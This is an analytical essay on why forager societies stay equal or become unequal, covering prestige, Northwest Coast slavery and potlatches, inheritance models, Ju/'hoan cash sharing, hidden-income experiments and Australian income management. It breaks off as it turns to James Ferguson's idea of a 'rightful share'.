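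Women's role depends on the sanction. Among the Ju/'hoansi, older women are especially likely to start public criticism, and Thomson and colleagues suggest that this may make retaliation less likely. Mbuti women have rituals in which they mock typically male behaviour. But the most severe sanction depends on weapons, and the men are the ones who hunt with bows and poisoned arrows. Women also have less say than men in some matters. Hadza women don't get the cuts of meat that belong to initiated men, and among the Agta, parents commonly arrange marriages.

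The standing of the young is also mixed. Parents in some of these societies give children tasks but accept that a child may refuse. But the Mbuti occasionally thrashed a wrongdoer, only if he was a youth. Tomazo's proud hunter was also a young man, so the custom of insulting the meat may also have helped older men keep younger ones subordinate.

A change in where people live can make it easier for some to rise above the rest. After the Lanoh, foragers and traders in Malaysia, moved into larger settled communities in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership grew. Elders began to have more say in the decisions of younger men and women, saying the community needed this for unity and safety.

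### Dominance and prestige

A person can rise above others through dominance, by using force or threats to get their way, or through prestige, when others freely respect and follow them for their skill. Foragers strongly resist dominance but mostly tolerate prestige, which brings real advantages.

In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) collect some of the evidence that prestige brings advantages. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who combine foraging with gardening and make community decisions by consensus, prestigious men had more allies and got their way more often in group disputes. They also married earlier and had more children and more affairs. Researchers have found similar patterns in other societies, especially for skilled hunters. Healers can gain standing too, and Boehm names shamans with unusual powers,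 along with strong hunters, among the people a band has to keep in check.

Morgan and colleagues studied how unequal influence becomes when nobody forces anyone. In their model, 400 simulated people choose whom to copy. The chance of choosing someone depends on how far away they are and on (1 + P)^s, where P is the person's prestige, which grows each time someone copies them, and s is how sensitive people are to prestige. If two people are equally close and have prestige of 1 and 3, the second is twice as likely to be copied when s is 1 and almost seven times as likely when s is 2.76. Each new follower the second person gains widens the gap. When distance made no difference and s was 1.5 or more, everyone ended up following one person.

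The figure of 2.76 comes from an online experiment with 800 people in groups of ten. They judged whether more of 80 dots were blue or yellow. After ten rounds alone, they could choose a group member to copy in each round, knowing how often others had copied each person and how accurate each had been lately. The Gini coefficient for prestige, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has it all, averaged 0.47. People relied on prestige mostly when they had little information about accuracy. When they could see each person's results from ten earlier rounds, they gave accuracy more weight, but influence was just as unequal because nearly everyone wanted to copy the best performer.

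Morgan and colleagues conclude that human psychology favours hierarchies that are "autocratic yet non-coercive", and that this challenges the idea of egalitarian prehistory. The experiment supports the claim about psychology for influence over judgements. It is weak evidence about prehistoric bands because it left out the ways foragers restrain a successful person. Participants counted dots anonymously, so nobody could tease the best performer or accuse them of arrogance. They also gave up nothing by copying someone, and copying gave that person no power to give orders.

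People in a camp keep prestige from turning into power over others. *Emergence of inequality* distinguishes the passing differences in status that are common in egalitarian societies from inequality that lasts because heirs and institutions preserve it. A hunter's reputation is temporary, because his eyesight and aim will fail and he cannot leave them to his son. In his best years he can have more influence and perhaps more children, as long as he plays down his kills and gives no orders. Lee found that a very successful Ju/'hoan hunter might stop hunting for a while to let others have a turn at being recognized, and live on meat from people he had helped before.

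Under levelling, people thus still want status, but they have an incentive to seek it by feeding others. Generosity alone would not keep them equal, since chiefs on the northwest coast of North America gave away great quantities of goods at feasts called potlatches to outrank each other. A Ju/'hoan hunter can't outrank others by sharing an antelope, because the people he feeds belittle it beforehand as a pile of bones.

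## Why were some well-supplied foragers very unequal?

The chiefs who gave potlatches lived on wild food, as Ju/'hoan hunters did, but they had far more of it. Every year salmon swam up the rivers between Alaska and Washington State, and people caught and preserved enough to last the winter. Yet their societies had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves, so abundance alone did not make them equal.

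Lee, in *Power and Property in Twenty-First Century Foragers*, names the Calusa of Florida as another people who depended entirely on wild foods and had chiefs, commoners and slaves. Smith, Hill and colleagues (2010), in *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers*, found that of the 38 foraging peoples with usable data in a standard sample of the world's societies, 26 were egalitarian, 9 had hereditary slavery and 3 had social classes.

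### Plenty of fish, too few hands

Salmon rots quickly, so to eat it in winter, people had to clean, fillet, dry and smoke it soon after catching it. Their winter supply therefore depended on how many skilled workers they had in the fishing season as well as on the number of fish.

Wengrow and Graeber (2018), in *Many seasons ago*, describe how a shortage of workers to process fish led to slavery. Rules of decorum often barred nobles, and even commoner men, from doing this work. Households short of workers raided their neighbours for captives, mostly women, whose children also became slaves. Raids on winter stores also brought in processed food, including the oils that hosts served at feasts.

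Wengrow and Graeber estimate from nineteenth-century censuses that slaves made up as much as a quarter of a people's population, and compare this with the cotton plantations of the American South. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* gives 7% to 15% for a typical community. The figures are compatible because the higher one is a maximum. Either way, slaves did much of the work of turning a brief surplus of fish into plentiful food for the winter.

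### What a potlatch did

To hold a potlatch, a noble host on the Pacific Northwest coast invited people from other houses and villages to a feast. The host claimed a title or another inherited privilege in front of the guests and gave them food and goods. By accepting the gifts, the guests accepted the claim. The host seated them by rank, so everyone could see each guest's standing.

Much of the ceremony was a contest between nobles. Guests had to overeat greasy food while hosts praised themselves in speeches and poems. Rivals hacked heirlooms to pieces or burned them, and some hosts killed slaves. Kwakwaka'wakw chiefs in British Columbia threw candlefish oil, a staple food, on the fire.

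Giving raised a potlatch host's rank because he chose the date, the guests and the gifts, whereas a Hadza hunter gives when others ask and is owed nothing. A noble guest at a potlatch then had to give as lavishly in return or lose standing.

The host also gave away only what his property produced and kept the property. If his house owned a fishing site that yielded 1,000 units of food a year and he gave away 600 of them, his house would still own the site, which would yield another 1,000 the next year. A Ju/'hoan hunter who shares an antelope has no private supply of antelopes.

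Peoples to the south, in what is now California, held a different kind of feast. Wengrow and Graeber report that guests there ate everyday foods and were supposed to eat moderately. Village headmen gained money and reputation by hosting, but they also lent heirlooms such as obsidian blades to dance leaders, whereas a northern chief might have smashed them. So whether a feast makes people more equal or ranks them depends on its rules as well as on how much the host gives.

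### What makes a river worth guarding

The leading explanation for inequality on the coast is economic defensibility, which the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied to human territories in 1978. They argued that people defend a resource when they would lose more by letting others use it than by keeping them out.

Suppose that a salmon catch worth 1,000 units of food passes through one stretch of river, and that a few people can guard it with effort worth 50 units. If neighbours would otherwise take 30% of the fish, guarding saves 300 units and leaves the owners 250 better off. Guarding is worthwhile as long as neighbours would take more than 5%. If the same 1,000 units were spread over 100 square kilometres as nuts, roots and small game, and guarding them took effort worth 2,000 units, the owners would lose 1,000 units by guarding even if neighbours would otherwise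 take everything.

Predictability also matters. If the fish came to that stretch only one year in thirty and the owners guarded it every year, they would spend 1,500 to protect a single catch. A resource is therefore worth defending when it is both concentrated and predictable, as a salmon run is and a data centre may be.

*Weather, resources linked to slavery* (2005) reports the anthropologist Ian Keen's comparison of foragers on the northwest coast and in the American southeast with those of Australia. Reliable salmon, dense populations and defended territories went with marked inequality in North America, while erratic weather and patchy resources prevented it in parts of Australia. In *The Evolution of Equality*, McCall and Widerquist (2015) place the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari among the most egalitarian foragers, and similarly argue that they developed their sharing rules and gift networks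 to cope with the risk of finding no food. If that is right, a reliable supply removes one of the main reasons for sharing.

Guarding a river makes its owners richer than their neighbours, but does not by itself give them servants. *The economics of early inequality* (Dow and Reed, 2023) models how owners come to hire others. In the model, the people at a good site (insiders) can keep others out once there are enough insiders. Outsiders live on the remaining open land. Insiders hire an outsider only if the extra food that person would produce is worth more than the wage, which has to match what the outsider could get on open land.

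In an example with invented numbers, a site's food output is 100 times the square root of the number of people working there, and 25 insiders are enough to keep others out. They produce 500 units, or 20 each. A 26th worker would add about 10 units. If outsiders can get 12 units on open land, the insiders hire nobody, because a worker would want at least 12.

Now suppose the open land becomes so crowded that a person there gets only 5 units. Because the outsiders' alternative is worse, the insiders now gain by hiring 75 of them at that wage, which is almost exactly what the hundredth worker adds. Output rises to 1,000, wages cost 375 and each insider gets 25. Everyone at the site works on the same land, but an insider eats five times as much as a hired worker.

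Anthropologists call this situation circumscription, or blocked exit. Mattison, Smith and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Inequality*, define it as a steep drop in resources from one place to the next, or a social barrier, that makes leaving very hard and so lets powerful people exploit others more. The Hadza face no such barrier. On the northwest coast, other groups had already taken the good fishing sites, and the region was too densely settled for a family to start again elsewhere. Wilson and Codding (2021), in *The Marginal Utility of Inequality*, treat both blocked exit and an environment that varies a lot from place to place as necessary for material inequality within a group.

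### Testing defensibility

Smith and Codding (2021), in *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, tested whether defensible resources help explain inequality among 89 foraging societies of the Pacific coast. They scored each society's inequality by its social ranks, its unequal access to food and whether it had slaves, and accounted for similarities between neighbouring and related peoples. Societies that relied more on concentrated fish, mainly salmon, and had owners for those fish were more unequal than those that relied on wild plants. Measures of population pressure, group size and conflict between groups had little or no connection with inequality.

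In their later review, *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, Smith and Codding compared six explanations: food storage, population pressure, population size, warfare, the need for managers, and control of resources. They found robust support only for control of dense, predictable and concentrated resources by part of the group.

This is good evidence, but the inequality score includes unequal access to food, and one of the predictors is ownership of fish. A society where a few families own the fishing sites will almost automatically score high on both, so part of the link may come from how the two were defined. The evidence would be more convincing if ownership predicted slavery and hereditary rank taken separately.

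The timing is harder to explain. Smith and Codding (2023), in *Dimensions, Links, and Scales in the Behavioral Ecology of Inequality*, acknowledge a long lag between the first salmon fishing and the arrival of hereditary inequality and property rights. In the Salish Sea, around the present border between Washington State and British Columbia, large plank houses, food stores, owned resources and inherited rank emerged between about 3,200 and 1,000 years ago, according to *Assessing population dynamics in the Central Salish Sea*. If a guardable river were enough to produce hereditary rank, it should have appeared soon after people began fishing the river heavily.

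Defensibility explains inequality better over a longer period. Inequality based on inherited positions or classes is rare in the archaeological record before about 11,000 years ago, although some researchers dispute this (*Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* reviews the evidence). Mattison and colleagues point out that the climate became much more stable around then. Before that, a rich patch that a family had claimed might soon have become poor.

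### Stores and heirs

In 1982 the French anthropologist Alain Testart argued that the important division among foragers was between those who stored food on a large scale and those who did not. People who store food stay near it, can support larger populations and have something to accumulate. Someone who controls the stored food can also decide whether to feed supporters in a hungry month.

California doesn't fit this argument well. People there stored acorns in granaries and lived on them, but in most places they had neither a hereditary nobility nor many slaves. The anthropologists Shannon Tushingham and Robert Bettinger, whose work Wengrow and Graeber discuss, think this is because people do most of the work on acorns after storing them, whereas they do most of the work on salmon before. Suppose that a winter's supply of either food takes 100 hours of labour. People might do 90 of those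 hours before storing salmon, but only 20 before storing acorns. A raider who takes the salmon gets nearly finished food, while one who takes the acorns still has to grind them and wash out the toxins. Stored acorns therefore feed their owner almost as well as salmon but are much less worth stealing or controlling.

Storage, then, matters mostly when it turns labour into something other people can seize, but also when people can leave what they store to their children.

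Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, worked out how inheritance affects inequality in the long run. They count three kinds of wealth: embodied (such as strength, weight and skill), relational (such as partners who share food) and material (such as land and livestock). Measuring wealth in logarithms, they assume that

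household's wealth = β × parents' wealth + (1 − β) × average wealth + luck

The coefficient β (beta) measures how strongly wealth passes from parents to children. If it is 0, children of rich and poor parents can expect the same wealth. If it is 0.6, children whose parents have 10% more wealth than other parents can expect about 6% more than other children. Luck, such as an illness or a good harvest, creates new differences in each generation, and inheritance carries some of them forward. The variance of wealth eventually settles at the variance of luck divided by (1 − β²).

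Inheritance raises this long-run variance by about 4% when β is 0.2 and by 56% when β is 0.6. When β is 0.9, the variance is more than five times what it would be without inheritance. The last column below applies that formula to some of the β values that Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimated by comparing parents with their grown children.

| People | Main livelihood | Wealth | β | Long-run variance, compared with no inheritance |
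|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ache | Foraging | Hunting success | 0.08 | 1.01 times |
| Ju/'hoansi | Foraging | Exchange partners | 0.21 | 1.05 times |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Sea hunting | Shares in whaling boats | 0.12 | 1.02 times |
| Dominicans | Gardening | Land | 0.14 | 1.02 times |
| Datoga, Tanzania | Herding | Livestock | 0.62 | 1.63 times |
| East Anglians, 1540–1845 | Farming | Estates | 0.64 | 1.70 times |

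Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The Ju/'hoan figure comes from 26 pairs of parents and children, and the Ache figure from 49. But the gap separating foragers and gardeners from herders and farmers is large, and it also appears in the other peoples the researchers studied. Sons of good Ache hunters are not noticeably better hunters than other men, while sons of rich farmers usually inherit the farm.

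Smith and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.19 and a Gini coefficient of 0.25 across the foragers they studied. They note that this Gini coefficient equals that for income in Denmark, then the most equal country on that measure. Even when β is 0.25, a child born into the richest tenth is five times as likely to end up there as one born into the poorest tenth.

The comparison with Denmark is less informative than it looks. The forager figure averages Gini coefficients, ranging from 0.06 to 0.47, for things such as body weight, hunting success and boat shares, and the researchers weighted them by their own judgement of how much each kind of wealth matters. *Inequality on the Pacific Northwest Coast of North America* (2020), which measures inequality by the floor area and storage capacity of ancient houses, warns that Gini coefficients are comparable only when they are based on the same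 type of data.

The larger problem is that the sample includes no societies of the northwest coast type, because none survives to be measured. The average of 0.25 describes peoples like the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi, plus a few settled fishing peoples. It would surely have been higher if the sample had included a Kwakwaka'wakw village.

Even the Ju/'hoansi may once have been less equal than they were when Lee met them. Smith and colleagues cite Wiessner's finding that strong families held the best foraging areas and leaders had more authority before Bantu-speaking farmers arrived. The Ju/'hoan language has separate words for poor, ordinary and rich people.

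### Crowding and war

Studies of animal bones from the Salish Sea show that people there went on eating much the same animals, which is not what one would expect if they were running short of food. This is evidence against an explanation many archaeologists once gave for the region's nobles, that population growth caused food shortages and those with the best sites or the best organisation gained power over the rest.

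The whalers of Lamalera and the Meriam of the Torres Strait are also hard to fit into this pattern. Their population densities are 67 and 86 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.07 for the Ju/'hoansi, and each group lives in one large village all year. Yet Smith and colleagues found them fairly equal by the standards of settled coastal peoples. Families in Lamalera own whaling boats, and boat shares are the most unequally held wealth in the sample. But a man can also get a share by crewing a boat for long enough, and nobody can keep others off the open sea.

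Dow and Reed have a better version of the population argument, because in their model crowding on open land triggers inequality even if nobody is starving. They assume that better-fed people raise more children, so a richer environment or a better tool leads in the long run to more people, while food per person returns to its old level. As the population grows, the people at the best sites first close them to others and later hire commoners to work them, so the gain in productivity ends in inequality.

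The assumption that people have more children as they become richer is reasonable for ancient foragers but fits rich countries badly, since this has not happened there. In Dow and Reed's model, population growth produces inequality only if some sites are better than others and people can close them to outsiders, so their argument adds to the defensibility explanation more than it competes with it. Mattison and colleagues similarly conclude that crowding cannot produce lasting inequality unless some people control resources that they can pass on.

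People on the coast raided each other for slaves, but Smith and Codding found little or no link between conflict and inequality across their 89 societies. Violence can exist without lasting ranks. Ache men gained status partly by killing others, yet their bands had no formal leaders. Before they settled, the Ache moved camp 75 to 100 times a year, and a killer who frightened people had no fishing site to take over or winter store to live on.

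Some raiders, however, had no salmon river. Wengrow and Graeber describe the Guaicurú of the Paraguay River basin, who moved about for part of the year, hunted and gathered, and lived partly off the farming villages they had subjugated, whose crops took the place of salmon. The Guaicurú also held the best land in their area, so they are only a partial exception, but they show that an elite without a surplus of its own can capture people who produce one.

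### Refusing to live like the neighbours

Graeber and Wengrow object that all of these explanations treat foragers as if they only reacted to their surroundings. They argue that the peoples of California knew how their northern neighbours lived and deliberately built a different way of life. They call this schismogenesis, a process in which neighbouring groups define themselves against each other until their customs are very different.

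The Yurok and Hupa of northwestern California owned foraging grounds individually, could sell them, and used shells as money. They valued hard work and self-denial, and a successful man had to be slim enough to squirm through the tiny opening of a sweathouse. Collecting wood for the sweathouse was a religious act meant to bring a man riches, whereas on the Northwest Coast, carrying wood was work for slaves and unthinkable for a noble.

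Wengrow and Graeber also rely on a story that the Chetco of the Oregon coast told in the nineteenth century. The Chetco's ancestors arrived by canoe, enslaved a gentle and skilful people called the Wogies, and grew fat and lazy on their work. One night, after a feast, the Wogies ran away for good. Wengrow and Graeber read this as a warning against keeping slaves. That is plausible, but the story was written down when only two Chetco families were left, and the surviving version also explains the Chetco's name for white settlers, so it can't show what anyone believed centuries earlier.

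Laws and customs are better evidence of a choice. A northwestern Californian who killed someone in war had to pay compensation as if for murder, so winning a fight could be expensive. People usually burned or buried a dead person's belongings, and a chief's untalented son had little chance of succeeding him. In terms of the inheritance model, the Californians had private property and money but kept β low for much of their wealth. Defensibility alone does not predict this, because these peoples also fished for salmon and owned their fishing grounds.

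Several facts limit the argument. The conifer forests of the northwest coast have few edible nuts, and salmon are more abundant there than in California, so the northern peoples could not simply have chosen to live on acorns. The Tlingit of Alaska had compensation laws like the Californian ones but also kept slaves. Inequality did not decline steadily towards the south. Smith and colleagues name the Chumash of the southern Californian coast as one of the more unequal foraging peoples, and the archaeologist Kenneth Ames includes that coast in a comparison of four regions where foragers developed complex societies.

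Resources seem to explain most of where foragers could support a nobility, while deliberate rules help explain why some peoples who owned rich grounds had none. Peoples can abandon such rules. The Klamath, who lived inland near the border of Oregon and California, began taking slaves and adopted parts of the potlatch after they acquired horses around 1800 and started dealing with Chinook traders. Their neighbours seem to have found this scandalous, but the Klamath now had faster transport for raids and richer trading partners.

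## What happened to sharing when money arrived?

The Klamath changed their customs after trade made them richer. Money reached the Ju/'hoansi recently enough that Wiessner could list what people owned before most of them earned any. *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks* (Wiessner and Huang, 2022) compares those lists with ones she made four decades later.

### Possessions in 1974 and 2018

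In 1974 Wiessner asked 51 adults at /Kae/kae, in Botswana, to bring out everything they owned. She wrote down how they had got each item and, for gifts, who the giver was, where the giver lived and how the two people were related. In 2017 and 2018 she repeated the exercise with 150 people in Nyae Nyae, across the border in Namibia, and recorded 5,465 possessions. These lists leave out money that people spend on food or hand to others, so between 2020 and 2022 two Ju/'hoan research assistants, Fanie Tsemkxao and Kashe Tshao, asked 188 people soon after a payday what they had done with the cash.

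At /Kae/kae, 69% of possessions had come through xaro, the gift exchange that linked distant camps. The average adult had 15 partners living 2 to 200 kilometres away and spent 4.4 months of the year staying with them. By 1997 people had about half as many partners, and by 2018 few knew anything about xaro except from stories. Parents, children and siblings still gave to each other often, but the share of gifts given by distant relatives and people outside the family fell from 23% in 1974 to 1% in 2018.

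People also owned more, though the rise was small for villagers. Villagers owned an average of 21 items at /Kae/kae in 1974 and 33 in Nyae Nyae in 2018, while people with regular jobs owned 59. Most of the money not spent on food went on comforts such as bedding, clothes and kitchenware. Wiessner and Huang had expected a bigger gap between /Kae/kae and the Nyae Nyae villages, and they take the small gap as a sign of how well xaro used to move goods around.

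The 44-year comparison cannot separate the effect of cash from the effects of settlement and lost land. The Ju/'hoansi of Nyae Nyae lost over two-thirds of their traditional land to a game park and to Herero herders. They settled in permanent villages, and hunting and gathering now supply only 15% to 30% of their living. Settlement could have ended xaro visits even without money. A family that fled a drought used to hunt and gather for its hosts, but the wild food around a permanent village soon runs out, so a visitor today mostly eats what the host has bought. The two inventories also come from different countries, and a border fence has since cut off some of the movement between them.

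### Payday

The spending records are better evidence about money because they compare different kinds of income in one place at about the same time. Amounts are in Namibian dollars, worth about seven US cents each, and percentages are shares of the payment.

| Source of cash | People | Average payment | Shared | Spent on food | Repaid as debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual work | 9 | 942 | 21% | 50% | 1% |
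| Welfare | 44 | 888 | 12% | 36% | 21% |
| Conservancy benefit | 41 | 1,300 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Devil's claw harvest | 35 | 2,245 | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| Pension | 21 | 2,143 | 16% | 22% | 52% |
| Government salary | 38 | 3,563 | 7% | 19% | 38% |

Devil's claw is a plant that drug companies buy to make painkillers. Groups of families spend weeks or months in the bush harvesting it, taking bought food with them. Harvesters shared 25% of their earnings, while salaried workers shared 7%. Harvesters were also the only people who gave significantly more to distant relatives. Wiessner and Huang point out that devil's claw is the only income people earn by working together, which may be why they share more of it. But casual workers, who earned their money separately, shared almost as much, though there were only nine of them.

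The percentages also make salaried workers look less generous than they are. They gave away 242 dollars on average, more than people living on welfare or casual work. If they are paid monthly and always give that much, they give away about 2,900 dollars a year. Devil's claw harvesters gave 559 dollars, so they would need about five such paydays to match that, and the harvest lasts only about four months. Over a year, relatives may therefore still receive the most from a salaried worker.

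After 67 of the 188 payments (36%), the recipient shared nothing. According to Wiessner and Huang, people now believe that each person decides how to spend their own cash and needs to share only once their family has what it needs and wants. One person described telling friends and relatives that store debts, food and school uniforms come first, and that if nothing is left, perhaps there will be something next time.

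Debt makes it easier to refuse requests for money. Shops give credit to people with steady incomes, and pensioners used more than half of their payments to pay it back. Salaried workers ran up large debts for furniture, appliances and sometimes used cars. Someone who owes the shop most of a month's pay can truthfully tell a cousin that there is no money, though pensioners still give to their children and grandchildren. The old rule that those who have must give to those who lack still applies, but people avoid giving by making sure they have nothing when others ask.

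Some food sharing has survived. People still share the meat of a large animal widely, but they seldom kill one. Instead, they hold frequent tea and sugar parties, where most people present can join in until the teapots are empty.

### Unequal houses, equal neighbours

When only a few Ju/'hoansi had jobs in the 1970s, they gave away many of the goods they bought, to calm other people's jealousy. This giving stopped as more people earned money. Families in modern houses with bought furniture now live beside families in grass or mud huts. In a population of about 3,000, 17 salaried people own vehicles. They do not lend them, but they give lifts and ask for fuel money on longer trips.

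Wiessner and Huang found that this had not given the richer families power over the poorer ones. Neighbours still visit each other daily and share tea and tobacco. The Ju/'hoansi do not hire one another as household workers, and less than 7% of their debts are to other Ju/'hoansi, because nobody could enforce either kind of agreement. Women bought as many possessions with their own money as men did, but this measure makes the sexes look more equal than they are, since men hold 90% of the best-paid government jobs.

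Political levelling is as strong as ever. The Nyae Nyae Conservancy is a local body that looks after shared resources and pays each member a small yearly benefit. Over two decades, its members voted out seven managers or drove them to quit after accusing them of drinking, damaging vehicles, misusing funds or incompetence. Wiessner and Huang call these accusations questionable. Other managers resigned because they could not hold anyone to account. Few managers stayed long enough to learn the job, which has hurt the conservancy considerably.

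The Ju/'hoansi could remove a manager because the job depended on their consent, but they have no such power over a neighbour whose salary comes from the government. They also believe that no adult may give another orders. This belief once kept hunters from becoming chiefs, but it also means that no one can tell a wage earner how to spend his pay.

### What a banknote costs the giver

A hunter loses almost nothing by giving away surplus meat, but a person who gives away 100 dollars loses the same 100 dollars' worth of goods that the receiver gains. Money also keeps, is easy to hide, and can buy almost anything. A hunter with a dead antelope mainly has to decide who gets which piece, while someone with cash can always think of something else to buy, such as a blanket or a mobile phone. Wiessner and Huang observe that people now see many things they once merely wanted as needs.

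The giver's cost and the receiver's benefit are equal only when we count them in goods. For a salaried worker who has just received the average 3,563 dollars, 100 dollars is about 3% of the payment. For someone on welfare it is about 11%. If people value extra money roughly by how large it is relative to what they already have, the receiver gains about four times as much as the giver loses. Sharing cash can therefore still leave a community better off overall, and the gain grows with the gap between rich and poor. But the giver no longer has a reason to share, because he now gives up something he could have used.

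### Paying to hide income

Economists have tested how far people will go to avoid requests for money, mostly in farming villages and towns in Africa. The people studied are not foragers, but their relatives often expect a share of the money they see.

In *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, Jakiela and Ozier (2015) ran an investment game in 26 villages in western Kenya, with about 83 people at each session. Each player privately received either 80 or 180 shillings and divided the coins between two cups. Money in the "savings" cup was safe, while a coin toss either multiplied the money in the "business" cup by five or wiped it out. Some players could keep their results secret, while others had to tell the whole session what they had invested and whether they had won. Some of this second group could pay to stay silent.

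Nobody learned how much a player had saved, so someone with 180 shillings who invested 80 or less could pass for a player who had received only 80. Investing less to hide money was expensive, because a shilling in the business cup paid back 2.5 shillings on average. A woman who invested 80 shillings instead of 120 gave up an expected gain of 60 shillings.

When others would hear the result, women with 180 shillings were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest no more than 80, and 42 points more likely if close relatives were at the session. A husband's presence had no effect of its own. Men did not hide their money in this way. Jakiela and Ozier suggest that men may face fewer unwelcome requests, may spend more of their money where others can see it, or may not have noticed that a small investment would hide the larger sum.

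About 30% of the players who could afford the fee to hide their winnings paid it, giving up an average of 15% of those winnings. Paying 30 shillings to hide 200 makes sense only if a player expects to lose more than 30 to other people. From all the players' choices, Jakiela and Ozier estimated that women expected to give up about 4% of any income others could see, and about twice as much when relatives were present. These averages are far below 15% because most players did not think hiding their winnings was worth the fee.

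Outside experiments, people also pay to look poor. *Pretending to Be Poor* (Baland, Guirkinger and Mali, 2011) reports that 19% of loans from credit cooperatives in Cameroon went to members whose savings at the same cooperative covered the loan. These members paid a net 24% a year in interest to borrow money they already had. In interviews they said that borrowing made friends and relatives think they had no savings to give. Shop debts protect Ju/'hoan pensioners in the same way, but the pensioners also get goods for their debt.

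Pressure from relatives can also discourage work. In *The Social Tax*, Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2025) studied factory workers in Côte d'Ivoire who were paid by output. They offered some workers a savings account that was blocked for nine months and accepted only earnings above the worker's earlier level. Workers offered a private account increased their attendance by 6.5% and their earnings by 9.4%, and the gains came mainly from those who had reported strong pressure to share. In a further experiment, 60% of workers took up the account when it was private, but only 14% did when people they knew would hear about it.

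The workers gave no less to others than before, but the account accepted only extra earnings, so relatives could still ask for a share of the workers' ordinary pay. Relatives might have lost out if the account had hidden all of the workers' income.

### Giving when nobody knows

If people shared only under pressure, they would keep any money that nobody knew about. Barrett, Nourani and colleagues (2019), in *Altruism, Insurance, and Costly Solidarity Commitments*, tested this in four communities in southern Ghana in 2009. In four rounds over the year, they gave out cash prizes of 10 to 70 cedis, the largest worth a month's food for a family of five. Some people won in a public draw, and others picked a prize in private.

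People who won money in private gave more away, in larger gifts on average, and mainly to the neediest households in their network, who were often not relatives. People who won in public did not reliably give more than usual. Those with small or medium-sized networks passed money on to relatives, but those with very large networks stopped giving.

Barrett and colleagues explain this with a model in which people enjoy giving, but each further gift pleases them less. A winner of 70 cedis could give five relatives 14 cedis each. If 35 people expect a share, each would get only 2 cedis, so the winner may decide it is hardly worth the trouble and refuse everybody. Requests can also divert gifts from a poor neighbour who says nothing to relatives who are good at asking.

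In the Hadza token game, by contrast, most people who started ahead gave nothing. The Ghanaian winners knew whom they were helping and how badly off those people were, while a Hadza player saw only the back of a photograph. Private generosity seems to depend a good deal on knowing who is in need. The Ghanaian prizes were also windfalls, which people may give away more easily than wages.

### Insurance against hunger, or a tax on saving?

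Suppose a woman earns 100 a month and gives a tenth of it to her relatives. In one month out of ten she is ill and earns nothing, and they give her 90. Over the ten months she gives and receives the same amount, but she always has 90 to live on. For someone without savings or sick pay, this would be a good bargain even if her relatives kept a little for themselves.

The same relatives cost her much more when she tries to save for a sewing machine. People ask for what they can see, so they may ask again next month for part of any money she has not spent. If she has saved 100 and they take a tenth of what is left every month, she will have 28 after a year. Demand sharing therefore suits people who store little, but it can keep a wage earner from ever buying anything that takes a year to save for.

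Some of the evidence for this cost is weaker than the arithmetic. Jakiela and Ozier found that in villages where women hid more money in the game, households owned less and fewer people had skilled or formal jobs. But while requests may make people poorer, poverty may also lead to more requests. Relatives can also help people invest. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Angelucci, De Giorgi and Rasul, who found that families in Mexico pooled cash from a government programme and used it for investment as well as everyday spending.

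Sharing is better insurance when it includes people who live far away. A xaro partner 200 kilometres away might have food when people at /Kae/kae had none, while a brother in the same village would probably be suffering from the same drought. As Ju/'hoan giving has narrowed towards close relatives, it has protected people less well against bad seasons, and Wiessner and Huang report that seasonal hunger is still serious in Nyae Nyae. Pensions and wages make up for part of this loss, but people who have neither, and no close relative with either, have lost the most.

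Relatives' claims on people's money seem worth keeping where people have no other protection, provided they can also put some of it out of their relatives' reach. In an economy where machines do most of the work, it would matter less if these claims discouraged work but more if they prevented saving, because most income would go to people who own assets.

### When a government used the idea

Altman's *A genealogy of 'demand sharing'* traces how Peterson's idea spread from anthropology into popular debate about Indigenous Australians. In that debate, people used it to explain why individuals and households seemed to have no control over their wages and welfare payments, because relatives could ask for whatever came in. Altman argues that this explanation helped to justify government control of the payments.

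That control began in the Northern Territory in 2007, under a policy called income management. The government held back half of each welfare payment to be spent on essentials, according to *Compulsory Income Management in the NT* (2025), a briefing by NTCOSS, the territory's council of social service. The policy applied to all First Nations residents of remote Aboriginal communities, and to people in town camps and some social housing. From 2008 they could spend the withheld money with a card at approved shops. The minister responsible, Brough, told parliament that the vast majority of people on welfare spent it wisely, but that the right to welfare came with obligations (*Social Security And Other Legislation Amendment (Welfare Payment Reform) Bill 2007*, 2007). The policy nevertheless covered people because of where they lived, regardless of how they spent their money, and the government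 had to suspend the Racial Discrimination Act to introduce it.

In July 2026 income management covered 33,069 people, 82% of them First Nations, according to Markham and Klein's *Labor promised to end compulsory income management in 2022* (2026). Only 6% had chosen it, and officials had assessed 1% individually as needing it. In June the government removed the dates on which parts of the policy would have expired. Markham and Klein, who want the policy to be voluntary, cite research that links its introduction to lower birth weights, and write that no evaluation has convincingly shown that it meets its aims. Researchers from RMIT University told a committee of the Parliament of Australia that most people under the policy do not have the drug, alcohol or gambling problems it is supposed to solve.

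The Ivorian savings accounts were also a response to relatives pressing people for money, but each worker chose whether to open one and could keep it secret from her family. The Australian card restricts what its holder may buy but doesn't stop relatives from asking for the groceries.

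## Can strangers be paid a share as a right?

The anthropologist James Ferguson (1959–2025), who did much of his research in southern Africa, used the term "rightful share" for a payment that someone is due as a part-owner or member, and not as wages, charity or insurance. He drew the idea partly from the literature on forager sharing. A shareholder, for example, doesn't have to look for work or spend wisely to receive a dividend. Many people instead think of welfare much as Brough, the Australian minister, did, as help from taxpayers, who may therefore set conditions.

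### A share instead of a gift

Ferguson became interested in cash while studying development projects in Lesotho, when he divided their total cost by the country's population. He told Loher, Piart and colleagues in *On the New Politics of Distribution* (2016) that giving people the money would have had a huge impact, whereas the projects had very little.

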